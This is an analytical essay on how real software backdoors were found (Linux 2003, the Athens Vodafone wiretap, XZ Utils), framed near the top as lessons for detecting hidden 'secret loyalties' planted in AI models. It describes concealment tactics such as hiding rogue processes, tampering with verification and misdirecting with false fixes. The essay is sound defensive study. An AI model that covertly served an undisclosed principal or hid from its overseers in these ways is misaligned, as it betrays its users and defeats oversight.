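# How planted backdoors have been discovered, and what that implies for finding hidden loyalties in AI systems

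## What a planted backdoor is and how one comes to light

A planted backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately puts into a system to gain access or an advantage that the system's owners and users have not agreed to. The system can be a telephone exchange, a router, a program on a laptop or a chip. A simple backdoor lets anyone who knows a secret password skip the normal login. Both manufacturers and intruders have planted backdoors, and in several cases nobody has established who was responsible.

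Backdoors are discovered in very different ways. In Athens in 2005, the first sign was text messages that failed to arrive. In 2015, the network-equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code during a review of its own product. In 2020, an alert about a newly registered phone led to the discovery of the backdoor in SolarWinds software. In 2024, a login that took half a second too long exposed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

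People who work on AI security now worry about something similar in AI models. A hidden loyalty (many authors write "secret loyalty") is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model so that it advances a particular party's interests without disclosure. That party is the principal, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. Software has a long record of hidden functions that people eventually found, so it is an obvious place to look for lessons. The comparison is limited because programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, while an AI model learns its behaviour from data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, therefore expect tampering with a model to be harder to detect than a change to code.

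### How software reaches its users

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates the source code into a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Customers usually receive only the compiled program. An analyst who wants to know what is in it has to reverse-engineer it, working out what the program does from the machine instructions, which is slow. If somebody adds a backdoor during or after compiling, it won't be in the source code, so reading that code won't reveal it.

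After the sale, the maker keeps changing the product through software updates, new versions that customers' machines download and install, often without anyone checking them. Updates repair flaws, but they can also deliver a backdoor to every customer at once.

Most modern software relies on thousands of outside components, according to *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automated backdoor detection. The supply chain is all the people, companies, components and tools that contribute to a product before it reaches its user, and a customer who trusts the maker is in practice trusting all of them. An insider is someone with legitimate access to a system who misuses it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about people recruited by foreign intelligence services, ideologues and employees with a grievance, and in particular about executives, who can often override security controls.

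### Backdoor, flaw or disclosed feature

Official definitions disagree about whether a backdoor has to be deliberate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary's *backdoor* entry defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, which would cover a test account that a programmer forgot to delete. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy body, defined it in its 2020 report as "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*.

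Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that its implementer knows about and its end user does not, and that compromises the security the user believes the system to have. They break it into four parts. The input source is where the backdoor receives its signal, the trigger is the condition that activates it, the payload is what then happens, and the privileged state is the position of power the attacker reaches. In a router with a secret password, the login page is the input source and the check for that password is the trigger. The payload is the jump past the normal check, and the privileged state is being logged in as administrator.

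Thomas and Francillon distinguish backdoors from related concepts by comparing what a system's implementer designed, what the system contains, and what its user expects of it.

| | In the implementer's design? | In the actual system? | In the user's expectations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Impossible to tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability (an ordinary flaw) | No | Yes | No |
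| Standard privileged access (a disclosed feature) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scheme needs two adjustments to fit the historical cases. First, when an intruder plants a backdoor in a company's product, the "implementer" is the intruder, and the company is among the deceived. Second, the definition has to cover advantage as well as access, because a hidden function that makes a product behave better in official tests than in daily use gives the manufacturer an advantage without giving anyone access.

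Disclosed features are more disputed than the last row of the table suggests. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes three tests, all of which a mechanism must meet to count as a backdoor: it subverts the purposes that the maker disclosed to the owner, it runs without the owner's consent, and an undisclosed party controls it. He uses software updates as an example. An update service lets a company put new code on other people's machines, but it fails the tests because the owners know about it and know who runs it. If criminals break into the service, it is compromised but still not a backdoor, although what they send through it may well be one. A concealed part of the same service that let an unnamed party install software without the owner's authorisation would meet all three tests.

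By that standard, the Clipper chip of the 1990s was a disclosed access feature. It was a US government scheme for encrypting telephone calls while still letting the FBI listen. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier treats it as an attempted backdoor in Schneier on Security's *Defending Against Crypto Backdoors* (2013), but the government proposed it openly, so nobody had to discover it. A public backlash ended the scheme within a few years.

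Forgotten debugging access is harder to classify. *ROSA* counts it as an unintentional backdoor. A planted backdoor requires intent, so access left in by accident falls outside the definition. Thomas and Francillon observe that manufacturers often describe their backdoors as leftover debugging access, but a manufacturer that planted one deliberately can say the same.

### Why intent is hard to prove

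A deliberate mistake can be identical, character for character, to an honest one, which is what Thomas and Francillon mean by deniability. If the way into a system looks like an ordinary programming bug, the program itself doesn't show whether its author put it there on purpose. Investigators have to rely on circumstantial evidence. They can look at the log of changes to the source code, compare successive versions, ask whether anyone had a legitimate reason for the change, or look for code whose only use is to raise somebody's privileges. Thomas and Francillon accept that these methods rely on human intuition and give no concrete proof.

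Experts can remain unsure whether a flaw was planted. In September 2013 the press revealed Bullrun, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) to weaken encryption products, and security specialists re-examined old flaws for signs of tampering. A month later, Schneier judged that a notorious flaw in how Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, generated random numbers was probably not deliberate, but that A5/1, a cipher for mobile phone calls, had almost certainly been weakened on purpose. He wrote that a suspiciously named key in Microsoft's software "looks like a smoking gun, but honestly, we don't know".

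Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real backdoors, all with an explicit trigger such as a password written into the program, and concluded that the manufacturers should answer for them. Their one deniable example was built by other researchers as a demonstration. Real planters may still use deniability more often than this sample suggests, because anyone who mistakes a deniable backdoor for a bug will record it as a bug, and surveys of backdoors will leave it out.

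### The discovery chain

A backdoor comes to light only if it leaves a trace and someone notices the trace, pursues it and recognises what it is. A trace is any observable effect of the backdoor or of its use, such as an error, a delay, a log entry or a difference between two copies. The person who notices the trace may not be the one who pursues it or recognises what it is.

An attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux in November 2003 shows all four steps, and the emails about it survive. The developers kept the master copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system named BitKeeper. A second copy, in a system named CVS, was available for people who disliked BitKeeper. On 5 November Larry McVoy, whose company BitMover made BitKeeper, told the developers' mailing list that somebody had altered the public CVS copy directly (McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*).

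The trace was a mismatch between two copies that should have been the same. An automatic job compared the copies' checksums, short numerical fingerprints of the files, every night and sent an email if they differed. McVoy credits this job with the catch in his second message in the thread (2003). Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) and InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) differ slightly, pointing to the change's missing link to an approved original. McVoy was there, so his version is the better evidence for what raised the alarm.

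McVoy did not at first assume an attack. He spent part of the day checking whether his own export program had caused the mismatch, then had the file repaired and reported the incident. Twelve minutes later, Dharm (2003) asked in the same thread, "Out of curiosity, what were the changed lines?" Another developer, Zwane Mwaikambo, found them odd. About two hours after the first report, a third, Chad Kitching, asked whether this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy answered, "Good eyes, I missed that," in an exchange that Ladd (2003) quotes. The two added lines looked like a routine error check, but they gave full control of the machine to any program that made a certain invalid request.

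So the man who noticed the trace had not recognised what it was. Jones (2003), in *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*, adds that at least two very experienced programmers had looked at the lines and seen only slightly odd code. This matters because people disagreed about how dangerous the change had been. McVoy believed that without the nightly check, users of the CVS copy could have unknowingly passed the change on to the real kernel. Torvalds (2003), the creator of Linux, replied that no such route existed, because the people who merged changes directly did not use the CVS copy, and any change to a core file that arrived by email would be read through and need an explanation. The demand for an explanation might well have stopped the change. The read-through is less reassuring, because the lines had looked only slightly odd to the first people who read them.

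The main evidence that the change was deliberate is that somebody had apparently broken into a server to insert it. InfoQ describes the lines as resembling a simple typing error at first glance, though the function they were in had no reason to deal with a user's identity. Thomas and Francillon cite this case to show that a change log can identify a backdoor's author, but that overstates what could be learned from the log. One of the suspect entries carried the user name of David Miller, a developer the others trusted, and Freedom to Tinker concluded a decade later that the real author will probably never be known.

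If any step fails, the backdoor normally stays in place. A backdoor that nobody has used yet may leave no trace, and a trace in a log goes unnoticed if nobody reads the log. A technician who notices a fault may just restart the machine, and an engineer who investigates it may blame the network. The Linux case was unusual because McVoy had restored the file before anyone understood what was in it. His fix would have removed the backdoor even if nobody had recognized it, but the developers would then have misjudged the break-in.

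Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the previous one did. All four then succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. But a backdoor in regular use may leave many traces, and each is another chance to discover it. Missing one trace may therefore only lengthen the dwell time, the period between the planting of a backdoor and its discovery.

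### Accident, anomaly, audit and tip

An anomaly is an unexpected observation, whether a person notices it or a standing alarm flags it. An audit is a deliberate examination of a system to find out what it contains or does. A tip is information from someone who knows or suspects something, including leaks and whistleblowing. An accident is a discovery by someone doing unrelated work.

Thomas and Francillon recognise two of these routes, in which someone reverse-engineers a program by hand or observes suspicious events such as odd network traffic. They attribute the vast majority of discoveries to manual analysis. That may be true of the products they studied, but the proportion need not hold for a telephone exchange. Their eleven examples are routers, cameras, video recorders and a network drive, all of which a researcher can buy and take apart at home.

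The categories also overlap, since most accidents begin with an anomaly, and a single case can pass through several of them. A workable rule is to classify the first signal and the final confirmation separately, each as an anomaly, an audit or a tip, and then to ask whether the person who caught the first signal was looking for wrongdoing. If that person was doing something unrelated, the discovery was an accident, even if experts later confirmed it. In the Linux case, the first signal was an anomaly caught by a standing check, and the confirmation was a small audit in which several people read the changed lines to work out what the code did. The discovery was not an accident, as McVoy wrote that his team ran such checks because they were "trained to trust noone".

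The rule is harder to apply in the following invented case. A hospital technician installing an update on forty infusion pumps notices that the file on one pump is slightly larger than on the others and reports a damaged download. The manufacturer's engineers take the file apart and find a hidden password. The discovery looks like an accident, because the technician noticed an anomaly without suspecting a backdoor, and the engineers' audit then confirmed there was one.

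The discovery would no longer count as an accident if the technician had compared file sizes only because the hospital's security office put that step on the installation checklist two years earlier to catch tampering. The technician's state of mind would be the same, but the office would have been looking for wrongdoing. If the office had added the step only to catch incomplete downloads, the discovery would still count as an accident. The classification depends on why the check existed. Published accounts often leave that out, and such cases belong in any tally as "unclear".

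## Athens, 2005: text messages that failed to arrive

For about seven months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties copied the mobile phone calls of the Greek prime minister, several of his ministers, the mayor of Athens and about a hundred other people, including military officers, journalists and peace activists. All of the targets were customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The intruders had put software into four of its switches, the large computers that connect calls. The first sign was a fault report about text messages, and the people who handled it thought they had a delivery problem.

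In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the technical story from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. Most of what the public knows about the discovery comes from their account.

### A wiretap that administrators could not see

In most countries, police with a warrant can have a phone company tap a customer's calls. Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, which supplied a lawful-interception function in two parts. One part runs in the switch and sends a copy of each tapped call to a police line. The other is a management program that records each request staff enter. An auditor can compare the taps in the switch with the recorded requests, and a tap without a matching request is probably illegal.

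A software upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone's switches the ability to copy calls, but the company had not bought the program for managing wiretaps. The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful taps did not take effect until March 2005. Vodafone therefore had no list of approved requests to check the copying against. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* that built-in wiretap functions are dangerous and easily abused.

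The intruders registered their first prepaid phones in June 2004 and installed software in three switches between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics opened on the 13th. Whenever a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of fourteen prepaid "shadow" phones. Someone could listen to the call there and probably record it, though nobody has found any recordings. In late October the intruders installed the software in a fourth switch but did not use that switch for monitoring.

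Routine administration did not reveal any of this, for several reasons. Ericsson builds its switches so that technicians can change the software while it runs, because a restart would cut off calls, including emergency calls. The intruders could therefore install the rogue code without interrupting service. They also altered the list of running programs that the switch showed its administrators, so that it left out the rogue ones. Technicians normally verify the existing code before an upgrade, but that check apparently found nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had tampered with the check. The log of commands given to the switch might have helped, but Vodafone kept it for only five days because it needed the space for billing data.

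The listing and the verification both ran on the compromised switch, so whoever controlled the switch could control the results.

### From undelivered messages to 6,500 lines of code

The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* reports that someone installed an update to the rogue software at 7:56 p.m. on 24 January 2005. Errors appeared within seconds. The update had interfered with the forwarding of text messages from another operator's network, and hundreds were not delivered. Customers complained, and an automatic failure report went to Vodafone. The published accounts don't explain the cause in more detail. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline, the errors that exposed the wiretap came from the fourth switch. The intruders had begun setting up two test numbers there that same day, so it was the only one of the four switches they had not been using to spy on anyone.

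The errors seemed harmless and stopped the next day, so Vodafone could reasonably have dropped the matter. Instead, it followed the normal procedure for an unusual failure and sent its logs and data to Ericsson, which made the switch, for diagnosis.

Ericsson's engineers began with the dumps, which are complete copies of a switch's programs and data. The switch makes them regularly so that technicians can restore it after a failure, and technicians can read them on another computer without using the switch's own commands. There the engineers found two areas of memory that held the monitored phone numbers, and then the programs that used them. The programs were in machine code, so the engineers had to reconstruct an approximation of the source code, about 6,500 lines long, and run it in simulation to see what it did. They could then search older dumps to establish when the tapping had begun,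 which numbers it covered, and who had called whom.

Ericsson told Vodafone what it had found on 4 March, 39 days after the first error. Its incident report, which The Intercept obtained, described unauthorised changes that introduced interception "in such a way that it is not visible to any observer". Once the engineers had the code, they had little doubt that it was deliberate. It ran to thousands of lines and copied the prime minister's calls to prepaid phones, so it could not pass for a typing error as the two lines in the Linux case could.

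By the rule set out earlier, the first signal was an anomaly and the confirmation was an audit. A standing alarm for delivery faults caught the anomaly, and nobody who handled it was looking for wrongdoing, so the discovery counts as an accident. Bellovin's other lesson from the affair was that everyone who designs or runs a system should take logging seriously, because the logs that matter may have nothing to do with security.

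The wiretap worked for more than five months before the intruders' own maintenance exposed it. They had to keep changing the lists of targets and shadow phones on a live system that belonged to someone else, and each change could break something. The XZ Utils backdoor also caused the slow logins that led to its discovery. A backdoor that needed no changes after it was planted would offer fewer such chances to find it. The Athens intruders do not seem to have noticed the danger, since they were still adding credit to the shadow phones on 18 February, while Ericsson was analysing their code.

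The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* judged that without this bug the snooping might have gone on for years. The wiretap could also have ended undiscovered. On 11 February, before Ericsson had reported anything, Vodafone upgraded one of the three working switches to a newer software release and unknowingly wiped out the rogue code on it. Upgrades to the other switches would presumably have done the same. The intruders would then have had to reinstall their software and risk another fault, or give up.

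The wiretap left other traces. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Vodafone and Ericsson had all the information they needed to discover it. A statistical comparison of call records might have revealed that the shadow phones received calls whenever certain customers were talking. Phone companies already ran this kind of analysis for marketing.

A second possible trace appears in the notebooks of Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning. In October and November 2004 he recorded that certain antennas seemed overworked and that colleagues were trying to find out why. His brother told The Intercept that these antennas were the ones connected with the wiretap. If he is right, engineers noticed a trace about three months before the text messages failed and began investigating it, but did not recognise what it was. The evidence is thin because the connection comes from a relative who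 read the notes after the scandal, and antennas in a large city can be busy for many reasons.

### What the quick removal cost

Vodafone's technicians isolated the rogue code on 7 March. The next day the company's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it, and he informed the government only on 10 March, so the police had no say in the decision. *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment, gives the same sequence of events. While the software was running, the shadow phones received calls, and investigators could have used their radio signals to locate them and perhaps the people holding them. The head of the Greek intelligence service later told investigators that the deactivation meant "our hands were tied".

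Koronias said that the company had to react immediately. That defence is partly reasonable, because each day of delay would have exposed more of the prime minister's conversations to strangers, and a phone company should not decide on its own to allow that. But Vodafone could have asked the authorities before acting. When it reported the affair, it went to the prime minister's office rather than directly to the police or the ADAE, the independent authority for communications privacy.

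Prevelakis and Spinellis believe the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then switch off their phones. But according to their timeline, the shadow phones made no outgoing calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson informed Vodafone and four days before the removal order. If the phones were switched off that day, somebody may have warned the intruders as soon as Vodafone knew, in which case the removal did less harm than its critics think. However, the shadow phones were used to receive copied calls and seldom dialled out, so a few days without outgoing calls may not mean they were off.

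More evidence disappeared over the following months. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to access the switches. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy. Vodafone also destroyed the visitor sign-in books at one site after their six-month retention period ended. Those books covered the days when the update went wrong, and according to a state report the last person to access the switch at that time had a visitor's badge. The police could have impounded the equipment but apparently feared disrupting the network, so they mostly interviewed employees and took what Vodafone gave them.

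The dumps survived, which is why so much is known about how the wiretap worked. Most of the lost records were ones that might have connected it to a person. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis, standard industry practice was to keep all data, isolate the affected part of the system and coordinate with law enforcement.

In December 2006 the ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. The digital-rights group EDRi reported that the fine was for obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software, while The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* cited a failure to protect the network adequately. Vodafone said it would challenge the decision in court. Belic (2007), in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*, reported a further €19.1 million fine from the telecoms regulator for breaching privacy rules. Prevelakis and Spinellis worried that punishing operators in such cases encourages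 them to keep quiet about the next one. Their concern is fair, although the charge of failing to report was aimed at that kind of silence.

### Who did it

The Greek government disclosed the wiretap in February 2006 and attributed it to unknown people. Two years later, according to *Greece admits defeat against Olympic phone-tapping spies* (2008), the judicial authorities closed their investigation without taking action against anyone.

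Some suspicion fell on insiders. Intracom Telecom, an Athens company, had written a considerable part of Ericsson's switch software for fifteen years, so the rare skills the wiretap required were available locally. According to a 2006 ADAE report cited by Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, the participation of Vodafone insiders was "absolutely necessary" in certain phases. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought inside help would have made the early stages much easier but found no conclusive evidence of it.

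Tsalikidis's family found him hanged in his apartment on 9 March 2005, the day after the removal order. Some people have thought that he helped the intruders, and his family's lawyer thought that he had discovered them, but nobody has established any involvement. The first investigation concluded that he had died by hanging and found no sign of a crime. After an exhumation, two of three coroners considered the cause of death unclear. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had failed to investigate properly, because prosecutors had closed the case without addressing inconsistencies such as a broken neck bone consistent with strangulation (*Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee*, 2017). The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder* reports that a third Greek investigation concluded he was murdered. Even if that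 is correct, it does not establish who ran the wiretap.

The most detailed accusation is against US intelligence. The shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens, in an area that included the US embassy. The Intercept cites an unnamed former senior US intelligence official, who said that the NSA installed the wiretap with the Greek government's approval to help protect the Olympics, promised to remove it afterwards, and then secretly switched it back on. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirm that NSA hackers targeted Greek communications providers in preparation for the Games, but the passages The Intercept quotes do not mention the wiretap software.

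The official said that the Greeks discovered the operation by triangulating signals that led to the embassy, but according to parliamentary testimony, Ericsson's analysis of the dumps uncovered it. The official may have been confusing the discovery with the later work on the antennas. Still, the discrepancy weakens the official's story because this is the part that outsiders can check best.

The phone purchases are better evidence because they do not depend on an anonymous source. Greek investigators traced four phones to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens. Greek Reporter's *Warrant issued for former US embassy employee on Greek wiretapping scandal* (2015) says that three of them served as shadow phones. According to a prosecutor's report that The Intercept obtained, somebody had put the SIM card from one of the four into a handset registered to the embassy, and investigators found more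 than 40 calls to and from embassy numbers. This connects the embassy to the purchase but does not show who wrote or installed the software.

The case against a particular person is weaker. In February 2015 an investigator issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a former embassy employee whom The Intercept identifies as a CIA officer. Greek Reporter reports that he bought the phones, but in the prosecutor's report the shop's manager said only that Basil's wife, whose family owned a home a few miles away, was known there. Basil did not respond to The Intercept's interview requests, and a cousin insisted that he could not have done it. The CIA and NSA declined to comment. Statewatch's *GREECE* records that a prosecutor later proposed that Basil stand trial for spying, but no verdict appears to have followed.

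## XZ Utils, 2024: a login half a second too slow

The Athens intruders tampered with switches that an honest manufacturer could later examine. The XZ Utils attacker was one of the project's two maintainers, so anyone who reported a fault to the project might have been reporting it to the attacker.

XZ Utils is a free set of tools that compress files without losing any data. Many basic parts of Linux rely on it, including the kernel and the programs that install other software. Most people get Linux as a distribution (such as Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora), which is a complete operating system that volunteers or a company assemble from thousands of separate projects, each installed as a package. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils.

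### How a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin was for years the unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, which meant he decided which changes entered the project and published its new versions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, came to share the job.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list in October 2021, and more followed. From April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was too slow to accept them. A second account, Dennis Ens, joined in, and both urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathized and again suggested that Collin pass the work on. By the end of that month, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

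Jia Tan was adding changes directly by 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first message, and published a release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval. Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes, because many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. At the time, they would have been hard to tell from ordinary rude users. Andres Freund, the engineer who later found the backdoor, helps maintain another free project and told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he had seen people behave worse.

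Jia Tan put most of the backdoor into the project on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day.

### From a compression library to the login service

The backdoor targeted SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine over a network. Most distributions use a version called OpenSSH, which doesn't need XZ's compression library, liblzma. (A library is code that other programs load and use.) But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified OpenSSH so that, once ready, it notified systemd, the program that starts and supervises a machine's services. To send the notice, the modified version loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma.

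So on these systems the login service loaded a compression library that it never used for logins. On distributions that had not modified OpenSSH, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, it did not load the library. Where the backdoor was active, anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the machine without logging in. The code also included some measures to conceal the backdoor.

### What Freund noticed

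Freund works at Microsoft on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In March 2024 he was measuring whether a colleague's change had slowed it down. The difference was only one or two per cent, so he needed a machine that was doing nothing else. His results varied more than he liked, and when he looked for the reason, he found login processes using a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was open to the internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in under invented names. The login service should have used almost no processor time to reject them.

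Freund stopped and restarted his investigation a couple of times. He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which code is using the processor, and traced the activity to liblzma but not to a specific function. Then he remembered that around 27 February, after some package updates, PostgreSQL's automated tests had begun to fail under valgrind, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. He had looked into it, run out of time and suppressed the warning, as he explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). Some of the names in those valgrind reports also appeared in the profile.

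*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a public message of 29 March, reports the measurement that made the case famous. A login under a nonexistent name took 0.299 seconds to fail before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards, an increase of 0.508 seconds. Freund timed logins only after the processor use had made him suspicious, and he says the version in many accounts, which begins with the delay, is a myth. The delay then gave him a quick way to check whether the backdoor was active.

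Finding the cause took Freund a few days. He first built the library from the project's public repository, which stores the source code and the history of every change. The fault disappeared. At first he thought he had built the library wrongly, and later that someone had tampered with Debian's package. Another clue was that the build produced the same file more than once with different contents, and one version was about 50 kilobytes larger.

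The explanation was in the release files, the archives of source code that maintainers publish with each new version. They contained a part of the backdoor that was missing from the repository. Freund found that Jia Tan had added the other files involved. He thought it less likely that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer than that Jia Tan was involved, because Jia Tan had been active for several weeks and had discussed supposed fixes with other people.

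Normally Freund would have told the project's security contact, but that was Jia Tan too. On 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0, he wrote privately to Debian and to a security list for distributions, and went public the next day. Researchers often wait much longer to disclose an ordinary flaw so that developers can prepare a fix. Freund argued on Oxide and Friends that this case was different because somebody already knew how to use the backdoor, and users could remove it simply by going back to an earlier version.

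The discovery was an accident under the rule applied to Athens, because Freund was not looking for wrongdoing when he noticed the first anomaly. He then confirmed the backdoor through his own audit. Writing on Mastodon as AndresFreundTec, he said he had "accidentally found a security issue". The discovery would still count as an accident if the valgrind failure were the first signal, since PostgreSQL ran those tests to catch programming errors.

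### Warnings that others explained away

Freund was not the only person to see something odd. The dates below come mainly from Cox.

| Date in 2024 | Who saw it | What they saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Gentoo | Crashes in version 5.6.0 | Jia Tan repaired what seems to have been an ordinary bug |
| About 27 February | Freund | Valgrind errors in PostgreSQL's tests | He suppressed the warning |
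| 4 March | Red Hat distributions | Valgrind errors in liblzma | Jia Tan supplied a false fix, then altered the backdoor |
| March | Freund | Login processes using too much processor time | He traced the cause |

The backdoor itself probably did not cause the Gentoo crashes. Gentoo's login service did not load liblzma, and Cox attributes the crashes to a separate change that a "Hans Jansen" contributed in 2023. The backdoor depended on that change, which could also pass for an innocent attempt to make the software faster.

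Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, came much closer to finding the backdoor. Its errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started. On 8 March Jia Tan published a change that supposedly fixed them, which Cox describes as an effective misdirection. Jia Tan actually fixed the errors a day later by replacing the backdoor files and releasing version 5.6.1. Anyone who installed that version and saw the errors stop would have had good reason to believe that the 8 March change had fixed them.

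People at Red Hat noticed a trace of the backdoor and began to investigate, but did not recognise what it was. They accepted an explanation from the project's maintainer, whom most engineers would ask. Vodafone had done the same when it sent its data to Ericsson, and that worked because Ericsson had not planted the software.

The day after the disclosure, Mark W. (2024) asked users on valgrind's mailing list to always take such errors seriously and investigate them. The advice is sound, though Freund had already tried to follow it in February. He was busy with other work then, but he had the skill to find the cause, and he found it a month later.

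People's behavior also offered signs. A Fedora packager said afterwards that the backdoor's apparent author had spent several weeks pressing him to adopt the new version because of its "great new features". On 25 March "Hans Jansen" reappeared to ask Debian for version 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history elsewhere supported the request. Freund now thinks maintainers should treat pressure to give up control of a project as a serious warning. Such pressure proves little by itself, because overworked maintainers get impatient messages all the time.

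### How far the two versions spread

Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable version on 26 February and to its testing version on 5 March. It moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, one day before Freund's private report. Fedora had shipped the backdoored library in its development version and the Fedora 40 beta, and openSUSE had distributed it too. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1. Debian went back to the older code the same day.

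Freund wrote that the few distributions with the bad versions had them "mostly in pre-release versions". Banks and hospitals mostly don't use pre-release versions for important servers. The 30,000 packages are therefore what the backdoor might have reached if it had got into the stable versions. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, knew of no evidence that the attacker had used the backdoor on anyone.

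Copies of the backdoor stayed in circulation for longer. Docker Hub is a public library of images, which are ready-made software environments that developers download and build on. *Persistent Risk* (2025), from the security company Binarly, identified 12 Debian images there from March 2024 that still contained the backdoor. Other people had built on those images, bringing the total to more than 35. Binarly searched only a small portion of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, so the real number may be much higher.

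Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 Debian images, but Debian left them in place. Binarly accepted that users should choose up-to-date images. But four of the images that others had built on the Debian ones were still the latest version available, so choosing the newest would not have protected the people using them. The practical danger is small, because an attacker would need the private key and network access to a copy running the login service.

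### A lucky escape, or many eyes?

A reader of the Linux news site LWN wrote on the day of the disclosure that everyone had been "very, very lucky". Freund replied that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). His machine had no graphical desktop and nothing else running, and with a web browser open he might have missed the bursts of activity. He had also turned off the processor's temporary speed boost to get steadier measurements, which made each burst last longer. Strangers' scanners kept triggering the fault. He doubts he would have persisted if he hadn't remembered the valgrind error.

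Defenders of open source have a different explanation. They argue that if anyone can read the code and many capable people use it, somebody will find what is wrong, and they often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's remark that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Reactions to XZ were divided in the usual way, and 404 Media's *the xz backdoor highlights the vulnerability of open source software* presented the attack as evidence of both the strengths and weaknesses of open source.

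The XZ case is evidence against the "many eyes" argument as a claim about people reading code. Nobody found the backdoor by reading it, partly because someone reading the repository could not have seen all of it. But reviewers also missed changes that were visible. On 28 February, Jia Tan made a change with a typo that disabled a security feature in XZ, and Cox's timeline records no objection before the disclosure. In 2021, Jia Tan had replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and the change was accepted. Lins and colleagues are unsure whether the libarchive change was related to the attack.

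The argument is stronger as a claim about people using software. Within 33 days both Freund and Red Hat had seen traces of the backdoor. Distributions offer unstable and testing versions partly so that demanding users will find faults before everyone else does, and Freund was such a user. He was one of the people who worked most on PostgreSQL's performance, so it is not very surprising that he was measuring small differences in speed. It was more a matter of luck that so little else was running on the machine and that he had the earlier error to connect with what he saw.

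Openness also helped once Freund was suspicious, because he could compare Debian's package with the project's repository and see who had changed what. He described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and he left much of the code unexplained. Specialists analysed it within days and discovered that the backdoor worked only with one particular key. Lins and colleagues regard this ability to bring many experts to a problem quickly as a major strength of open source. With a closed product, Freund could only have examined the compiled program and contacted the maker's support desk, where in this case the attacker would have been handling reports.

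It is harder to say whether someone else would have found the backdoor. If it had reached the stable versions, thousands of administrators would have had slower logins, and each competent one would have had a chance to discover the cause. But those chances are not independent if everyone accepts the same false fix. Jia Tan had already fixed one set of symptoms within five days and might have fixed the delay too.

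The backdoor could also have become useless before anyone found it. On 5 March the systemd developers accepted a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma automatically. Distributions that adopted the change would have cut the backdoor off from the login service, much as Vodafone's upgrade removed the rogue code from one of its switches.

Freund suspects that the attacker saw that the systemd work would end the opportunity, and so rushed out a backdoor that was slower than it needed to be. If so, what looked like luck was partly the result of precautions by people who knew of no particular threat. The dates only partly support this. The formal proposal appeared on 29 February, five days after the release of 5.6.0, so it cannot have hurried that release, but two mentions of the plan in late January might have.

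### Would a routine check have caught it?

Routine automated valgrind tests detected a fault within days at PostgreSQL and within nine days at Red Hat, though neither set of tests was meant to find backdoors. The tests didn't reveal the cause, and since March 2024 several researchers have looked for a check that would have.

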